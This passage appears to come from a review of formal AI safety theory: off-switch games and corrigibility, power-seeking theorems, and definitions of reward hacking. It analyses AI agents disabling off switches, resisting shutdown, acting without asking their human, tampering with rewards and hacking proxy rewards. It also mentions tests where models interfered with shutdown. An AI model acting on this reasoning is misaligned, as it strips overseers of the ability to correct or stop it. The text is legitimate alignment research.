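Now suppose the robot is 90% sure that the action is worth +10, with a 10% chance that it is worth −20, and the human makes the wrong choice 30% of the time. Acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.7, so the robot acts. If it waited, it would lose 2.7 from good actions she wrongly stopped and save only 1.4 from bad actions she rightly stopped. It would wait only if she made mistakes less than about 18% of the time.

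At the original odds, the same fallible human would still be worth asking, because waiting would yield 1.8 and the best alternative 0. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues extended the model to arbitrary beliefs about the action's value. They found that deference essentially depends on how confident the agent is in its own decision and in the human's. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reports a similar result for a robot that estimates the human's utilities from what she communicates. If she is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

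Even with a perfect human, the robot may gain very little by waiting. Suppose its belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with a mean of 5. If the standard deviation is 10, waiting is worth about 2 more than acting. If it is 2, waiting is worth only 0.004 more, and the robot wouldn't ask if asking lowered its payoff by 0.01. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing that the main results require that getting human feedback not lower the payoff.

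Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, so designers can't solve the problem by making it doubt everything. Extra uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss is larger with more available actions.

### Whether this is corrigibility

The robot waits only while it expects the human's choice to be better than its own. Many people would call an agent corrigible only if it accepted correction whether or not it expected this. Under the 2015 list, an agent should have a reason to shut down whenever someone presses the button, even if it thinks the press is a mistake.

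A robot can also lose its reason to wait by learning from other sources. At the original odds, waiting for the human who makes mistakes 30% of the time is worth 1.8. If the robot could instead disable its switch, read her old letters, and then decide correctly 95% of the time, that would be worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 20 = 5.3, so it would disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists it as a third condition on deference, besides well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human. Alignment researchers use the term *fully updated deference* for the general problem that an agent that has learned all it can about what people want has nothing more to learn from their objections.

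Defenders of the approach can reply that a robot should not always defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult in the car, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. On this view, a robot should defer to people because they know something it doesn't, and should stop deferring when deference would only make things worse for them.

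The approach also has an advantage over utility indifference. The indifferent robot would dismantle its button to get 0.1 more work out of the copper wire. The uncertain robot in the first example would lose 6 by doing so, because it values having someone who can stop a mistake.

These replies are good as long as the robot's confidence is justified. But people most need an off switch when it isn't, and a wrongly confident robot does the same calculation and decides not to wait.

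### Changing the assumptions

Several researchers have tested the robustness of the original theorem by changing the game's assumptions and checking whether the robot still defers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers programming errors. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the more general model behind the off-switch game, a robot has to use a human's actions to infer what she wants.

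In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half. Only the human knows which case applies. But there is a 10% chance that a sign error in the robot's reward function makes it count the bad case as worth +54. The risky action then looks better to the robot in both cases, so no order from the human can change its choice. It also ignores a later order to shut down. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, she would be better off without the robot.

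The original theorem doesn't apply to this robot because it assumes the robot reasons correctly about what the human might value. Carey argues that a shutdown button is for cases where every other safeguard has failed, so it should depend on as little as possible, for example on one small module that engineers have verified. If the robot's code forces it to obey shutdown orders, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts the risky one. She then gains 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot may still find a way to avoid situations where the button works.

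Garber and colleagues instead changed what each side knows. In one of their examples, an AI has some code that would delete files on a human's computer. She knows which version of the operating system she has but not which kind of code the AI has, and the AI knows only the kind of code. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
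|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The best plan is for the AI to run older code without asking and ask only about newer code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the AI sometimes acts without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational and it has exactly the same goals as she does.

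Giving the human more information can even make the AI ask less often. In a variation with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always asks if she can see only the first digit of the version number, but asks about just one kind of code if she can see the whole number. One reason is that when the AI asks selectively, she can infer which code it has, and this helps her more if she knows her exact version. If she knows everything the AI knows, it can always defer without loss, but people worry most about AI systems that know much more than their operators.

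Garber and colleagues ask why anyone should mind if the AI bypasses the human only when doing so maximises her payoff. Their main answer is that the payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about. If so, an AI that is right about the function can still be wrong to bypass her, and the model can't represent that mistake.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons why an AI might not defer. First, it might not value learning. The theorem about free information concerns agents that maximise expected utility, and an agent with a different decision rule may value information differently. Second, even an AI that values learning might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer, which applies when the human makes mistakes.

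Suppose the robot that is 90% sure of +10 knows only that the human's error rate is between 0 and 30%. An expected utility maximiser that thinks all these rates equally likely can use their average, 15%. It values waiting at 7.35 and acting at 7, so it waits. A robot using the max-min rule, which fits many people's choices about Ellsberg's urn, values waiting at its worst case, 5.7, so it acts. Both robots would wait if they knew the human never made mistakes, because waiting would then be at least as good as acting, whatever the action was worth.

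After these changes, the theorem shows only that an expected utility maximiser that shares the human's goal will defer if it expects deferring to lead to better results than deciding alone. Whether a real AI system would expect this depends on its beliefs, which the theorem takes as given.

### Rewarding deference directly

An alternative is to reward deference for its own sake. *The Veto Variable* attributes one version of this idea to Paul Christiano, in which training rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, developed a formal version for the game of Garber and colleagues, with messages from the AI added. The agent's utility has five parts, which Nayebi calls heads:

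1. Deference: +1 for waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if all its messages are true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: a penalty of up to 1 for side effects, which the agent measures by how much it changes the prospects of various other goals.
5. Usefulness: the value of the task, between −B and B.

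The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights that put safety ahead of usefulness. Suppose B is 10 and the weights are 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1. An agent that waits instead of acting gains 200 on deference. It loses at most 120 on truthfulness, 50 on caution and 20 on usefulness, or 190 in total, so waiting always scores higher than acting.

Nayebi proves that with suitable weights, every optimal policy in the one-round game waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, avoids side effects, and is as useful as possible within those limits. The deference result isn't surprising, because the largest term in the agent's utility rewards waiting. But this agent waits no matter how much it knows or how poor the human's judgement is, so it fits the idea of unconditional deference much better than Hadfield-Menell's robot does.

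One disadvantage is that the agent asks for approval every time. Carey objected to a related design because an agent that always defers loses the autonomy it was built to have. Nayebi's agent can also choose which true things to tell the human, and its usefulness head favours those most likely to lead to the decision the agent rates best. The caution head is supposed to stop it from misleading her into irreversible outcomes, but it may still steer her towards reversible ones. So the definition doesn't specify what counts as manipulation, which was also a problem for Harms's measure.

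Nayebi also proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to the human implies the other. Suppose an action is worth −2 to the human and shutting down is worth −1, but she approves everything. An agent that waits, tells her the truth and then acts is corrigible by the definition, and she loses 2. Now suppose the action is always worth a little more than 0. An agent that disables the switch and acts at once benefits her but isn't corrigible.

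This helps explain the disagreement about the off-switch game. The only objective of Hadfield-Menell's robot is to benefit the human, and it defers when doing so helps her. Nayebi's agent defers even when it doesn't help, so guaranteeing that she benefits requires a further assumption about her. Nayebi assumes that she is vigilant, meaning that she shuts the agent down whenever she has reason to expect its action to be worse than a shutdown, and that a shutdown does no harm on average. Vigilance requires much of the human competence that the deference theorem did not assume.

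### What "provably" depends on

A real system would have to learn the five heads from data, and it might not find the best policy. Nayebi therefore bounds the probability of a safety failure in one round, where a failure means acting or switching off without approval, lying, or causing side effects. If the learned utility is never wrong by more than m, and the agent's policy falls short of the best one by at most c, this probability is at most C × (c + 4m). C depends on how much room the weights leave. With the example weights, and 0.5 as the smallest caution penalty above zero, C is 1/10 + 1/50 + 1/5 = 0.32. If c and m are both 0.1, the probability of failure is at most 16%.

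An error of 0.1 is very small when the total utility can vary by more than 400 points. Multiplying every weight by ten would divide C by ten, but it would also make any error in a head count ten times as large. If m were 1, the bound would exceed 100% and guarantee nothing.

The result depends mostly on the premise that the learned utility is never wrong by more than m. This resembles the premise in Wentworth's argument about proxies, and no finite set of tests can establish it. Nayebi's abstract describes heads learned to a given mean-squared error, but the proof uses the largest error. An estimate that is wrong by 200 in one situation in a million, and right in all the others, has a mean-squared error of only 0.04, but an agent that searches for high scores may find that one situation.

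The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker. The bound includes a factor equal to the sum of 1/γᵗ over the rounds, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1/4 and ten rounds, this factor is about 350,000, so the errors would have to be tiny for the bound to be useful. A larger γ makes the factor smaller, but the designer can meet the theorem's other conditions by choosing weights only if γ is below 1/3, or lower still if small caution penalties are possible. An agent with such a low γ hardly plans ahead.

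For higher values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, which means cutting them off at some limit. If every round's reward must lie between −M and M, waiting can gain the agent at most 2M in the current round. But the proof also has to allow for a loss of up to 2Mγ/(1 − γ) in later rounds, which is at least 2M once γ reaches 1/2. Using the same limit in every round therefore won't work, so the designer would have to limit later rewards more tightly than the current one.

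The guarantee of benefit over many rounds is weaker still. Nayebi says it is nontrivial when the worst-case average usefulness of a safe round is at least B, which is the most that any round can be worth. This condition holds only if every safe round is as useful as possible, and the formula then requires the errors to be zero.

Other properties hold by assumption. Any agent the original builds is corrigible because Nayebi defines the building action so that the new agent inherits the same heads. The theorems also don't cover an agent whose reward someone has tampered with. Nayebi proves separately that an agent maximising a single reward will tamper with it if one action can permanently replace it with a much larger constant. The weighted sum of the five heads is also a single number, so the same argument seems to apply. Nayebi replies that the weights make the safety heads dominate, and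 a later version adds a penalty for changing the agent's values. But the tampering action would replace that penalty too, so the guarantee seems to require that no such action be available.

In the 2025 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi calls the design the first "implementable" framework for corrigibility and suggests ways to estimate each head in a language model, such as using tests of factual accuracy for the truthfulness head. In the 2026 workshop version, he instead claims the first complete formal solution "in the off-switch game". He says the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models and leaves methods for learning the heads to future experiments.

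## Power-seeking theorems in Markov decision processes

Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that an agent with almost any goal, even fetching coffee, has a reason to avoid being switched off. In Bostrom's 2012 version, some aims would help an agent succeed "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Researchers call this claim *instrumental convergence*. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists survival, resources, information and protecting one's current goals among the usual examples, and suggests that many or all of them are forms of power.

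Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computing equipment to prove a mathematical conjecture. Sceptics reply that such fears project human instincts onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tried to clarify the dispute by proving what the best policies in a Markov decision process usually look like.

### A formula for power

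Turner and colleagues start from a common philosophical view, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives people power in this sense because it helps with many goals, and being tied up takes power away. In an MDP, a reward function R stands for a goal. Let V*(s) be the highest discounted total of R that any policy can expect to collect starting from state s. The definition is

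POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where the average covers all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by their probabilities. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't control. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into a reward per step. Without it, the total would generally grow without limit as γ approached 1.

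For example, suppose an agent can never leave its current state and gets a reward of 0.6 per step, with γ = 0.9. The discounted total is 6. Subtracting the current step's 0.6 leaves 5.4, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.6 again. POWER is therefore the reward per step that an agent with a randomly chosen goal could expect from the next step onwards if it acted perfectly.

Suppose a robot at a junction can either enter a shutdown state, where it stays for good, or go into a room with two exits, each leading to a different end state where it also stays for good. Let the reward of each state be an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number, and the room has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two. If γ is close to 1, rewards along the way hardly matter, so the robot should head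 for whichever of the three end states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to have it, so shutdown is optimal with probability 1/3.

The formula does fairly well on Turner's own test, which is that the mathematics should bring the concept back to mind. But it assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any goal. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have the reader pick a winning lottery ticket, yet nobody would say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They therefore offer a second version, which uses the policy the agent would actually come up with instead of the best one.

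The two versions can rank states differently. Suppose one room leads to two end states that are easy to find. Another leads to three, but two of them can each be reached only by picking the one right action out of an astronomical number. With the same random rewards, the original formula gives the second room more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. An agent that will never find the hidden actions can average only 1/2 there, so the revised formula ranks the first room higher.

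### What "most reward functions" means

POWER depends heavily on which goals the agent might have. If the agent is certain to value shutdown at 1 and every other state at 0, the shutdown state has the most POWER. To get results that don't depend on a particular choice of possible goals, Turner and colleagues take any reward function, rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count the arrangements that favour each action.

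A 2022 sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrates the count with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose a game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. Of the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings, two give the 10 to death and four give it to an ending in which he survives.

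A claim holds "for most reward functions" if, whichever reward function one starts with, at least as many arrangements support it as oppose it. This is weaker than the word "most" suggests, because an even split is enough. The count also gives every arrangement equal weight, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely in practice. They prove two main results of this kind:

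1. A state that gives the agent more options has at least as much POWER, for most reward functions.
2. An action that leads to more options is at least as likely to be optimal, for most reward functions, provided the agent can't reach the same states in some other way.

Formally, one state has at least as many options as another if swapping the names of some states turns every course of events available from the second into one available from the first. The room has more options than shutdown by this definition. Swapping the names of "shutdown" and one of the end states turns "stay shut down" into "stay in that end state", which is possible from the room, and the other end state can also be reached from the room.

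The proof pairs up reward functions. If shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of an end state beyond the room makes the room the better choice. This swap turns different arrangements that favour shutdown into different arrangements that favour the room, so at least as many arrangements favour the room as favour shutdown.

These symmetries are rare in realistic environments, so Turner and colleagues also prove a more widely applicable result about agents that maximize only their long-run average reward. Such agents tend to end up in parts of the environment with more states they can settle in. A shutdown state is a single state that the agent can't leave, so avoiding it is optimal under most reward functions. In Pac-Man, this implies that the player should avoid immediate death under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

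The theorems are not true by definition, because seeking POWER sometimes requires a detour. In one example, a longer road leads to three end states and a shorter one to only two of them. The longer road leads to more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is worth taking only when the extra end state is the best.

Turner and colleagues conclude from these results that an agent maximising its average reward would generally stop people from deactivating it if it could. They also conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They state that the theorems apply only to optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments and do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

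### Dreamland

In the example of the robot at the junction, the probability of 1/3 came from describing shutdown as a single state. Suppose the designers instead describe it as three harmless states, in which the robot counts sheep, goats or cows, and let the robot choose among them. This doesn't change how safe people are, but three of the five end states are now on the shutdown side, so the probability rises to 3/5.

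| Description of shutdown | POWER on the shutdown side | POWER of the room | Probability that shutdown is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Three states | 3/4 | 2/3 | 3/5 |

This fault is *encoding dependence*, which means the result changes when someone describes the same situation with a different set of states. Attempts to assign probabilities by treating cases as equally likely have long had this problem. For example, red gets a probability of 1/3 if we divide the possible colours of a ball into red, blue and green, but 1/2 if we divide them into red and not red.

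Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, bases an objection on this fault. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than the rest of the environment, so by the second theorem most reward functions favour entering it.

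A defender of the theorems could accept this conclusion, but then telling AI systems about Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. Alternatively, the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but thinks it gives up the style of argument that made shutdown look unlikely. If a thousand states of counting sheep deserve no more weight than one, then shutdown being one state among many is no evidence that agents will avoid it.

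The objection seems right. In the small example, if the three shutdown states always have the same reward, the probability that shutdown is optimal goes back to 1/3. If the robot also values the two end states beyond the room equally, that probability rises to 1/2. The result therefore depends on which differences between states the agent cares about. Arguments about coherence face the same problem in Grace's example of the traveller, who either wasted her money or paid for a holiday, depending on what counted as an outcome.

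### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad also objects that the theorems concern the wrong conclusion. Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe depend on a strong form of instrumental convergence, in which a wide range of agents would pursue some aim so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. This goes well beyond the claim that power is useful. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

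Avoiding shutdown matters mainly at a later stage of such an argument. If an AI were already trying to take control, its resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't simply switch it off, but it wouldn't show that the AI would try to take control in the first place. The conjecture about accumulating resources would help show this, but Thorstad points out that Turner and colleagues offer no extended argument for it. Their definition of POWER is also compatible with harmless aims, since an agent that wants to save the whales has more POWER when it is better able to save them.

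*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of the critique, compares POWER with three kinds of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes. AI systems might hold illegitimate power over people, leave them unable to build good lives, or take away their influence over the direction of civilisation. The theorems don't establish any of these, because the model contains no people whose power could change.

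Work by another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, only partly supports the theorems. Thorstad reports that Gallow, assuming little about an agent's goals, finds only a few convergent aims: keeping options open, preserving one's current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. The first agrees with Turner's results. But Gallow does not think seeking power belongs on the list, and argues that disempowering people might even close off options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

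### Relabelled rewards and actual agents

An agent acts on the rewards it has, so learning that it would behave differently if someone rearranged them doesn't directly help predict what it will do. Thorstad therefore calls these rearrangements "motivationally inert". He thinks the natural defence is that the agent *could easily have had* the other rewards. On this view, if most arrangements favour avoiding shutdown, an agent that accepts shutdown is a lucky outcome, and developers who train many agents should expect many that resist.

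Thorstad answers with an example about helping an old lady across the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If these are the only options, robbery comes out best in one of the two ways to arrange the values. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 arrangements, and a crime comes out best in 18 of them. But having more crimes to choose from doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his values were not assigned at random. He expects a superintelligent agent with reasonable training to learn, in a similar way, that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

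The first half of this reply is convincing, since a count of arrangements gives a probability only if the process that produces the agent is equally likely to produce each one. Turner and colleagues had already conceded that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they thought it might be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The second half, that training will probably go well enough, needs its own evidence. As part of his evidence, Thorstad describes a conversation in which he asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research, a danger that Stuart Russell had described. This suggests that the model understood why the plan was wrong, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system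 will act. In Palisade's tests, some models interfered with a shutdown after being explicitly told not to.

Thorstad argues that anyone who claims AI will seek power should first specify what kind of power they mean, and then explain how seeking it would lead to catastrophe. He also doubts that strong conclusions can follow from almost no assumptions about the agents, a lesson he takes partly from Gallow and sums up as "nothing from nothing". A better argument would include assumptions about how a system works, what it can learn, and the environment in which its developers train it. These assumptions bear on a theorem's applicability, and would make it narrower but more informative.

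### Agents that are not optimal

The original theorems also assume that agents follow optimal policies, which trained systems rarely do. Turner and Tadepalli replace this assumption with *retargetability*. Suppose some adjustable setting, such as a reward function, determines what an agent does. The agent's decision procedure is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if a single rearrangement turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. Then, for any setting, at least as many of its rearrangements favour B as favour A. If n such rearrangements always lead to different settings, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

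A decision procedure need not be intelligent to be retargetable. In one example, a procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and has Pac-Man die if the number is 1 and survive otherwise. Changing the 1 to any other number turns death into survival, so the procedure is retargetable, and five of the six settings keep him alive. A procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable, because no setting changes what it does.

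Turner and Tadepalli's larger example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An older learning algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards can't make it go anywhere else. With an algorithm that explores better, increasing the value of a sword in another room can lead the agent to fetch it. They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because people want methods that can teach many different tasks. They expect sufficiently advanced methods to produce agents that seek power under most settings.

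The game also shows that the result depends on whether one rearranges values attached to actions or to outcomes. The agent begins with five possible actions. Suppose only climbing down the ladder avoids death. If the agent chooses by comparing values attached to actions, at least four times as many arrangements favour one of the other four actions as favour climbing down, so it tends to die. If it compares values attached to outcomes, most arrangements favour climbing down, because the game can continue in many more ways than it can end immediately.

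Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying but also less useful, since people want AI systems to achieve results. This is reasonable, but whether a trained system compares actions or outcomes depends on the system and can't be determined from the theorem.

Part of the analysis uses rewards that depend only on which items the player holds at the end, so it rearranges the values of items rather than states. This helps with the Dreamland problem, because splitting the "game over" screen into three doesn't create any new items. But someone still has to choose the list of items, and dividing "key" into "red key" and "blue key" would change how many there are.

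In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar dealt more directly with training. They assumed that a trained agent learns one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received, and argued that such an agent is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This assumption makes their result more relevant because it excludes goals that training would have corrected. The strength of their argument depends on which of the remaining goals training tends to produce. Thorstad groups their result with Turner's as one about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown rather than seeking power.

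### How far power can be ranked

Tarsney thinks the informal idea contains an important truth that can be stated without discounted rewards or a particular kind of environment. He considers an expected utility maximiser that makes a series of choices, some with uncertain results, until it reaches a final outcome. He gives it a random utility function to represent ignorance about its goals. Any rearrangement of the utilities among the outcomes is equally likely, no utility function is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others.

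In his simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery over outcomes that the other does, and at least one more. A random agent is then more likely to choose the more powerful position, and no expected utility maximiser strictly prefers the less powerful one. A more demanding definition requires the larger set of lotteries to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction, as it might if the agent gained money that helped with any goal. Almost every random agent then strictly prefers more power and will accept some risk to get it.

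Gallow warned that if we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then power is trivially useful. Tarsney admits that his first results are elementary, but thinks they still matter because they cover more specific aims. For instance, an agent that stays alive can usually choose to do nothing, which has roughly the same effects as being dead, so staying alive leaves it with at least as many possibilities as dying would.

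This argument avoids part of the Dreamland problem. Suppose the robot in the room can still shut itself down later without penalty. Then, ignoring the small effect of the delay, it never does worse by going into the room, however many states make up shutdown. The number of shutdown states still affects how often it *strictly* prefers the room: 2/3 of the time with one state and 2/5 with three. But if the robot cares about being shut down *now*, as its operators may want it to, waiting rules out that option and the argument fails.

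Real choices usually close off some possibilities and open others, so neither of the positions an agent chooses between includes everything the other offers. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof compares two positions, illustrated here with four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

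An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. One that is hard to please values only one outcome at 1 and the others at 0. Their highest expected utilities are:

| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the worst outcome, and the other agent wants a better chance of the best one. Neither position is more powerful for both agents, so predicting which position an agent will choose requires knowing something about its goals.

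The exception is *absolute power*, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser would do better in any other position. Almost absolute power is almost as attractive to an agent, unless its prospects are already very good or it would have to give up a lot to get it. His results are therefore more informative about an AI that has a good chance of controlling nearly everything than about one of many with similar abilities. For the latter, seeking power is risky and rules out alternatives such as a quiet life.

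Even absolute power in this sense need not take anything away from other people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza, each of whom would go along with whatever toppings anyone else suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. He expects power to become at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but leaves the conditions for future work. He also doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones.

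### Turner's reassessment

Turner has withdrawn part of the original case. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about trained agents, and says his first paper strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as what a trained agent tries to maximise. In a note, Turner and Tadepalli explain that reward changes a network during training and so affects its later behaviour, but this doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue reward in new situations. The optimal policy for a reward function may therefore be a poor guide to how a system trained with it will behave.

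He added warnings to the first paper but did not retract its theorems, and he remains proud of it. He thinks the sequel makes the same mistake to a lesser degree but, unlike the first paper, might apply to realistic agents and training methods. He finds its results informative about the default incentives of systems that choose between options based on their outcomes, such as how many diamonds each would produce. But he was reluctant to publicise the sequel because he thought it might reinforce worries about utility maximisation that he considers subtly misguided.

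## A formal definition of reward hacking

The power-seeking theorems take an agent's reward function as given. In practice, developers write a reward function or train a model to predict people's ratings, and the result only approximates what they want. For example, a system playing a boat-racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Developers train the system on the *proxy* reward, while the *true* reward is the one that would express what they want.

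Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the discounted total of the proxy reward that a policy π collects on average, and J₂(π) the same total for the true reward. The two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of proxy and true reward functions is *hackable* if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no change does this, the pair is *unhackable*.

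Suppose a robot divides its day between cleaning the attic, cleaning the bedroom and sitting on its charger. The attic is dirtier, so the true value of the robot's day is 2 × attic + bedroom, where each room's name stands for the share of the day spent there. The proxy is attic + bedroom, which measures only how long the robot cleans. If the robot spends half the day in the attic and the rest charging, the proxy is 0.5 and the true value is 1. If it instead spends 0.8 of the day in the bedroom and the rest charging, the proxy rises to 0.8 and the true value falls to 0.8, so the pair is hackable.

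### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The main theorem concerns environments with finitely many states and actions, and policies that may choose their actions at random. If two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all such policies, then either one of them gives every policy the same return, or both rank all policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the first case. The theorem covers every pair of reward functions, unlike the power-seeking theorems, which concern "most" reward functions.

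The result holds because a policy's return is linear in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Each possible day for the robot is a point on a graph, with attic time on one axis and bedroom time on the other. An hour in the attic trades for one hour in the bedroom along a line of equal proxy value, and for two along a line of equal true value. Where two such lines cross, a wedge between them contains days with a higher proxy value but a lower true value than the day at the crossing. For instance, giving up 0.1 of the day in the attic for 0.15 more in the bedroom raises the proxy by 0.05 and lowers the true value by 0.05. The wedge disappears only if the two lines coincide and both rewards increase in the same direction, in which case they rank all days identically.

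This reasoning holds in any region, however small, where the policy can shift in any direction, so considering only policies that nearly maximize the proxy doesn't rule out reward hacking. For example, a robot that spends 0.9 of the day in the attic and 0.05 in the bedroom has a proxy value of 0.95 and a true value of 1.85. Spending the whole day in the bedroom raises the proxy value to 1 but lowers the true value to 1.

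Limiting the robot to a finite list of policies can make an unhackable proxy possible. If it must spend the whole day in one place, the attic, bedroom and charger have true values of 2, 1 and 0 and proxy values of 1, 1 and 0, and no switch between places raises one value while lowering the other. Skalse and colleagues stated that every finite list of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, provided the policies' visit frequencies are not all the same. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out a small exception. If the robot's options differ only in how long it spends in the attic, every reward function ranks them from shortest to longest, from longest to shortest, or all equal, so no such proxy exists. The same paper derives the main theorem from a more general one, which also covers agents that have the right reward but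 a wrong model of their environment.

The result for finite lists becomes less reassuring as the list grows. Suppose the robot can divide its day into tenths, and the proxy is w × attic + bedroom. Then the pair is unhackable only if w is between 1.8 and 2.25. With hundredths, w must be between 1.98 and about 2.02, so the designer has to know the true value, 2, almost exactly.

### Whether the theorem rules out safe proxies

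Skalse and colleagues conclude from this that reward functions learned from people are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". Even a reward for a narrow task would be a hackable proxy for people's broader values. They recommend limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, or using methods that do not optimise a reward at all. They also recommend that developers who do train a policy on a learned reward check the policy before deploying it.

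But the definition also covers disagreements that do no harm. The proxy 3 × attic + bedroom overrates the attic and is hackable, because spending 0.1 more of the day there and 0.25 less in the bedroom raises the proxy and lowers the true value. Yet a robot that maximises this proxy spends the whole day in the attic, which is also the best policy for the true reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the same objection more generally, arguing that knowing a pair is hackable is not enough to determine whether the resulting policy performs well or badly.

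The definition also does not depend on whether training would ever find the policies in question. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to learn to solve climate change. A policy that solved climate change and left the dishes dirty would still be enough to make the pair of reward functions hackable. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and suggest relaxing it by ignoring pairs of policies whose true returns are nearly equal, or by taking account of how likely training is to reach each policy.

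A proof that a proxy was unhackable would be a safety guarantee, because no increase in the proxy could then lower the true return. The theorem shows that this guarantee is almost never available. It doesn't show that reward hacking will happen, just as the undecidability of "harm" for all programs doesn't show that any particular program is dangerous. Concluding that reward hacking will happen also requires experimental evidence that training tends to find changes that raise the proxy but lower the true return.

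### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition that was narrower in two ways. First, it should apply only to reasonable proxies. An agent trained on the exact opposite of the true reward will do badly, but nobody would say it had hacked a proxy. Second, it should specify how bad the result must be, since mediocre results are not necessarily hacking.

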